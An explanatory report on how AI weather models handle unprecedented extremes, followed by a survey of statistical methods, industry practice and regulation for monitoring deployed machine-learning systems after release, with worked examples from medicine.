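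The researchers trained the model on reconstructions of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, so for one version they removed every training example in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This excluded most cyclones in Categories 3 to 5 and removed a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained a control version that kept the strong cyclones but lost the same amount of other data, chosen at random. Two further versions each lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean basin.

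They trained each version five times from different random starting weights and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

| Strong cyclones in training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| All, with the full dataset | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| All, with a random quarter of other data removed | About the same |
| None | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
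| None from the western Pacific | Many Pacific storms well below 970 hPa |
| None from the North Atlantic | Many Atlantic storms well below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows the size of the error. Its winds increased by 85 miles per hour in one day. Almost all forecasts from the full and control versions reached Category 5. The version without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would first weaken and then slowly recover, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. The result looked like an ordinary forecast of a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign that it was wrong.

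Standard tests would not have revealed the problem either. The version trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and even on the paths of the strongest ones. Category 5 cyclones are too rare to have much effect on a global average.

The results for single basins show that examples from one ocean helped the model in the other, because cyclones in the Atlantic and Pacific work in much the same way. For three of the 13 Pacific storms, the version trained without strong Pacific cyclones did about as well as the full version. Storms outside the tropics also have very low pressure and remained in every training set, but they did not help, because they draw their energy from a different process and their winds relate differently to pressure.

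### How newer models handle unprecedented weather

In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai. The highest total in the training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, predicted the storm's timing and location but much less rain.

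To find out why GraphCast succeeded, the researchers trained it further on data in which they had capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours in similar storms outside the Dubai area. They left Dubai's own records unchanged. The model still predicted the right wind and pressure patterns, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm. GraphCast had therefore learned about heavy rain from storms elsewhere and applied this to a storm that was new to Dubai, much as FourCastNet did across oceans.

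Sun and colleagues also found limits to this ability when they examined five storms that each brought about 90–100 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast predicted only 30–60 mm, although its training data included a similar type of storm with 126 mm. This is partly because such models tend to smooth out small-scale detail, which lowers the peak rainfall they predict.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with a leading physics-based model on record-breaking local temperatures and winds from 2018 and 2020. Most of the AI models forecast ordinary temperatures more accurately, but the physics-based model was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind at almost all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record.

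*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison is unfair, because those AI models are trained to predict the average of all possible outcomes. Suppose a place has a 90% chance of reaching 36°C and a 10% chance of reaching 42°C, and its record is 40°C. The average is 36.6°C, so even a perfect prediction of it would not show that the record might be broken. A set of forecasts that represents the different possibilities would show a 10% chance of a new record.

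Newer AI models produce sets of forecasts. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them with the main European physics-based model on heat in 2022. For 39–45% of record temperatures, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, every physics-based forecast was too low. The figure was 9–17% for one AI model and 11–21% for the other. A statistical correction reduced the physics-based model's figure to 9–16%, but the AI models still gave more accurate probabilities of extreme heat. These results cover one year and one type of extreme, and a local record can closely resemble events elsewhere, as in Dubai.

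Cyclone forecasts have also improved. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, an AI model that produces sets of forecasts, predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physics-based set did. But FGN still underestimated the storms' strongest winds. One likely reason is that the grid used in global weather data is too coarse to show a cyclone's peak winds, so even a model that reproduced the data perfectly would predict winds that were too weak.

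In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) addressed this by also training a model on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Its five-day forecasts had an average error of 230 km in a storm's position, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based set of forecasts. Its wind forecasts were also more accurate than those of a specialised regional model, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center now use the AI model.

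Alet and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the view that machine learning does poorly on extreme events. The model forecasts dangerous storms well, but its training data included many strong cyclones. Its average accuracy on storms from 2023 to 2025 does not show how well it would forecast a storm stronger than any in that data, which is the situation Sun and colleagues created for FourCastNet.

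## Monitoring a deployed system

Developers cannot test a model against every change that might occur, so someone has to monitor it in use. Some checks need only the model's inputs, while others need the true outcomes or even an experiment.

### Tests on inputs

The simplest checks look for missing values, software errors and unusual numbers of predictions. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven group discussions with 37 people who work on such systems at banks and other companies. Faulty data was the main kind of failure and came up in six of them. One team noticed a sharp drop in its model's activity and traced it to an input that had arrived empty. Another discovered after a few months that a faulty filter had removed a quarter of its data.

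A *two-sample test* compares recent inputs with an earlier reference sample and calculates how likely a difference that large would be by chance. One example is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two samples. If 60% of a hospital's patients were under 50 in the reference sample and 53% are now, the gap at that age is 7 points. With 1,000 patients in each sample, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 6.1 points only about 5% of the time, so the 7-point gap triggers an alarm.

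The test can raise a false alarm when the distribution has not changed, or miss a real change. A stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer but misses more common, and both errors are harder to avoid with more inputs. If nothing has changed, a hospital that tests 22 independent inputs, each at the 5% level, will still get at least one false alarm in about two-thirds of its checks. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that testing many inputs together requires larger samples to detect a real change.

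Even when an alarm correctly detects a change in the inputs, the model may not have become less accurate. With 100,000 patients in each sample, the age test would detect a gap of 0.6 points, which would hardly affect most models. Conversely, half the images carry a marker at both hypothetical hospitals, so a test on the marker would find no difference between them, even though the marker rule works only at the first.

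Testing inputs together can reveal more. Suppose the shadow on the lung matches the diagnosis for 80% of patients at both hospitals. The marker and the shadow then indicate the same diagnosis in 77% of images at the first hospital but only 50% at the second. A joint test would easily detect this difference, but it would raise the same alarm for a model that ignores the marker and is as accurate as before.

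One team in Leest and colleagues' study reduces false alarms by acting only when several signals change at once, such as the share of missing values in an input and the distribution of the model's predictions.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods try to estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use the model's confidence, s(x). They first choose a threshold t on held-out examples with known labels, then apply it to the new data:

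share of held-out examples with s(x) < t = error rate on held-out examples

estimated error rate on new examples = share of new examples with s(x) < t

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 held-out images correctly, and its confidence is at least 0.7 on 900 of the 1,000. The method then uses 0.7 as the threshold, and if 780 of 1,000 new images reach it, the estimated accuracy on the new images is 78%. The images that reach the threshold need not be the ones the model classifies correctly, as long as there are equally many of each. On a range of image and text benchmarks, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

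No method of this kind can work for every shift, as the two hypothetical hospitals show. Suppose a model's only input is whether an image has a marker.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a marker | 500 | 500 |
| Ill patients among them | 475 | 250 |
| Images without a marker | 500 | 500 |
| Ill patients among them | 25 | 250 |
| Accuracy of the marker rule | 95% | 50% |

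The two hospitals differ in P(Y given X) but have the same P(X), so the model's predictions and confidence scores have the same distribution at both. A method that has labels only from the first hospital must therefore give the same accuracy estimate for a new hospital whether that hospital resembles the first or the second. The true accuracies are 45 points apart, so the estimate is wrong by at least 22.5 points in one of the two cases.

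Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, if the model can be any classifier, old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine its accuracy on the new data only when assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible P(Y given X). Covariate shift and label shift are both such assumptions, but they can give different accuracy estimates.

For example, suppose half the patients in the old data were ill, and a shadow appeared on the X-rays of 80% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones. A model that diagnosed illness whenever it detected a shadow was right 85% of the time. Shadows now appear on 17% of images, down from 45%. Under covariate shift, the model's accuracy is now 83%. Under label shift, only 10% of patients are ill and its accuracy is 89%. Nobody can tell from the unlabelled images which figure is right, or even whether accuracy has risen or fallen.

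### A decline that input tests missed

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated a shift that left the inputs unchanged. They trained a model on a survey about mental health in the technology industry to predict whether someone had sought treatment. The model's most important input was whether the person's mental health interfered with their work. They then built a simulator of the survey data and weakened the link between this answer and treatment by up to 50%, as might happen if more people turned to self-help.

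The model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the monitors that didn't use outcomes gave a reliable signal. One tracked changes in how the inputs varied together and never raised an alarm. Another measured how far each input's distribution had moved and raised alarms in 14 of the 21 steps, including two of the first five, when precision had hardly changed. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests flagged at least one of the 22 inputs in nine steps, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance if the inputs were independent.

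The simulation never changed the distribution of the inputs, so neither these monitors nor one based on the model's confidence could have detected the loss of precision. The experiment therefore shows how much precision a model can lose in such a case, but not how common such cases are.

Lafrance and colleagues also tested a monitor that used true outcomes and raised an alarm when precision was more than 5 points below its starting value. They assumed 300 cases a day, so the 20 steps after the starting point covered about 33 days.

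| Delay before outcomes arrive | First alarm | Predictions made during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | About day 10 | 0 |
| One week | About day 17 | 2,100 |
| One month | None during the simulation | About 9,000 |
| One year | None during the simulation | About 110,000 |

Even without a delay, the monitor raised one alarm, then none for the next three steps, and then one at every step after that. Each precision figure was based on roughly 265 positive predictions, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the first alarm may have been partly due to chance.

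How long labels take to arrive depends on the outcome, and *Validation is not enough* lists the delays for the original Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis labels take days to weeks because they come from billing codes or chart review. Transfers to intensive care are known within hours or days, but they also depend on hospital policy, so using them as an early substitute creates a proxy label. While waiting for labels, a hospital can watch for missing data and for changes in how often the model raises alerts and how quickly staff respond.

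Lafrance and colleagues propose running such simulations before release to find out which relations need monitoring. They weakened the link between treatment and each of the model's five most important inputs, one at a time. Only weakening the link with work interference pushed precision below 0.70 for several steps in a row, which happened after the link had weakened by about a third (95% interval 21% to 44%). The approach covers only the changes someone thinks to simulate, and it needs a reasonably accurate simulator.

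### What fresh outcomes reveal

A few hundred fresh labels can reveal a loss of accuracy that input tests miss. If a model is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 400 new cases measures its accuracy with a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

A 5-point fall is more than three times this error. If the hospital raises an alarm whenever measured accuracy is below 87.5%, it will get a false alarm in about 5% of checks and detect a fall to 85% about 92% of the time. With only 100 labels and the same false-alarm rate, it would detect that fall only about half the time.

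Dolin and colleagues recommend testing for a fall larger than some tolerance τ, so that staff do not respond to trivial changes:

old accuracy − new accuracy > τ

This also makes real problems harder to detect. With a tolerance of 2 points, a check on 400 labels would detect the fall to 85% only a little more than half the time. Repeated checks also add false alarms. When nothing has changed, monthly checks at the 5% level give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

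A sample large enough for the average may still be too small for a subgroup. If 5% of patients belong to a group, a random sample of 400 labeled patients includes about 20 of them, and the standard error for that group is nearly 7 percentage points. A hospital can label more patients from small groups, but only if it knows which groups matter. Staff can't do this for subsets like those OODSelect found, because no label identifies them.

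A hospital that tracks only a model's AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, can miss a decline in calibration. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients well, but their calibration got worse as the injury rate and its relation to the inputs changed.

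Fresh labels can also show whether a correction works. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines automatic corrections that adjust an image classifier to each new batch of images. One correction worked well when the images arrived in a mixed order, but reduced accuracy from 51% to 23% when they arrived sorted by class. Using a few labels to decide when to apply the correction kept accuracy at 51%. In another experiment, applying a correction to every batch lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, while using three labels per batch to decide when to apply it raised accuracy by 2.3 points.

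The labelled cases have to be representative, however. Confirming scans of flagged patients alone, for example, cannot show how many cases the model missed. Zhang and colleagues show that more labels can even make a wrong decision more likely. Let Δ be a correction's true advantage in accuracy, b the bias from the choice of cases, σ the standard deviation of a single comparison and m the number of labels. The chance of choosing the worse option is approximately

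Φ(−√m · (Δ + b) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a correction improves accuracy by 5 points, but the labelled cases make it look 3 points worse, so b is −8. If σ is 50 points, the chance of wrongly rejecting the correction is 62% with 25 labels and 88% with 400.

### When the model changes the outcomes

Even complete and timely outcome data can be misleading if the model has influenced the outcomes. A warning that prevents the predicted harm can look like a false alarm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model's AUROC can rise while patients get worse care.

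One remedy is to *withhold the model's output at random*. The model makes a prediction for every case, but staff do not see some of the predictions. The outcomes of those cases show what happens without the model's influence, and comparing them with the outcomes of the other cases shows whether using the model helps. A *holdout group* is a fixed set of people or wards for which nobody uses the model. It can reveal slower effects, such as staff coming to rely on the model, but the same people miss any benefit from the model throughout.

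Suppose a hospital has 1,000 high-risk patients a year, and alerts reduce their risk of a dangerous event from 40% to 20%. If the hospital withholds alerts for a random 100 of them, it can expect about 40 events in that group, 20 of which alerts would have prevented. The difference in event rates between the two groups would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the 20-point benefit would be clear. Withholding alerts for only 25 patients would reduce the number of preventable events to about five, but the standard error would rise to about 10 points.

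Withholding a model is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it helps. Withholding it becomes harder to justify once there is good evidence of a benefit, although changing conditions could later remove that benefit without anyone noticing. A hospital that cannot introduce a model everywhere at once can randomize the order in which wards receive it and use the wards still waiting as a temporary comparison group.

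Companies already use holdouts. In two of Leest and colleagues' discussions, teams described deliberately not acting on some of their model's predictions, cases that one participant called "control traffic". Teams in two other discussions said that regulation or business risk prevented them from withholding action. One of those teams asked customers whether its interventions had been appropriate. This avoids the ethical problem but gives weaker evidence, since a customer can't observe what would have happened without the intervention.

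A holdout requires a working model. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, July 2026) describes an *intervention test* that can detect whether predictions influence outcomes before anyone trains a model. Researchers assign each case a positive or negative prediction by coin flip, let people act on it, and compare the outcomes of the two groups. They use a coin flip because ordinary predictions depend on the patient's condition, so outcomes would differ between the groups even if the predictions had no effect.

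If α₀ and α₁ are the outcome rates after negative and positive predictions, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.84 · [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

The constant 3.84 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Outcome rate after a negative prediction | After a positive prediction | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 98 |
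| 10% | 12% | 1,880 |
| 10% | 11% | 7,219 |

This sample is too small for a dependable test. The expected test statistic only just reaches the significance threshold, so the test detects the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many cases.

Gower-Winter and Krempl also tried their method on data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random. Treating an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome, they found an effect for men's items but not for women's. The effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. The main version of the test assumes that predictions affect everyone in a similar way. If a positive prediction helped half the patients and harmed the other half equally, patients with positive and negative predictions would have the same overall outcome rate,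 and the test would miss the effect.

Random predictions can do more harm than a holdout, because people act on predictions that contain no information. A hospital could not assign "will die" at random if doctors responded by withdrawing treatment. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that deploying a model may be inappropriate if an effect is too subtle to detect without unacceptable harm and no other method can detect it. That would be a strict rule, because an effect too small to detect may also be too small to do much harm.

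### What hospitals and companies do

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that among US hospitals using machine learning, the share that evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. The share that checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% evaluated and monitored models after putting them into use. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the figures do not show whether the checks could have detected a silent failure.

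*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* states that most of the hospitals that monitored their models had no way to detect drift continuously. In radiology, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback, audits and reports of harm. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

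*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 people who work with machine learning in 11 countries. Of these, 77% said they monitored their systems, but only 47% used automated methods. About 60% said that finding and fixing a problem took two days or less, though this covers only the problems people found. Participants complained about false alarms and the work of choosing thresholds.

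Many companies still depend on someone noticing that an output looks wrong. Leest and colleagues heard this in five of their seven discussions, and one participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool". People can catch absurd outputs, but they are unlikely to notice a plausible error, such as a forecast of a moderate storm when a severe one is coming.

Little is known about how well monitoring tools work in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated the monitoring in a live system. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from industry sources and vendors' claims. *Operationalizing Responsible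 AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) also found that few of the 44 studies it reviewed tested their methods over a long period of real use.

### Legal duties

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loop. This clause does not cover models that no longer learn, though they can still change the outcomes they predict, as in the radiotherapy example.

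The Act's monitoring duty is broader. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks, but the article does not prescribe a test, sample size or holdout. A provider that measured only accuracy on recorded outcomes could therefore miss a self-fulfilling prediction.

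These duties are not yet in effect for most systems. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and certain kinds of policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must eventually comply.

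In the United States, the FDA encourages monitoring of medical AI but does not require every manufacturer to keep measuring a model's accuracy. It can order further studies for some devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that they learn about, but a silent failure may never lead to a report.

The FDA's guidance goes further than its rules but is not legally binding. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency advised manufacturers to describe in their applications how they would monitor performance after release. In September 2025, it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Separate guidance lets a manufacturer get advance approval for planned updates, including retraining, if it specifies how it will test them. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* lists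 monitoring after release as one of four critical gaps in US regulation.
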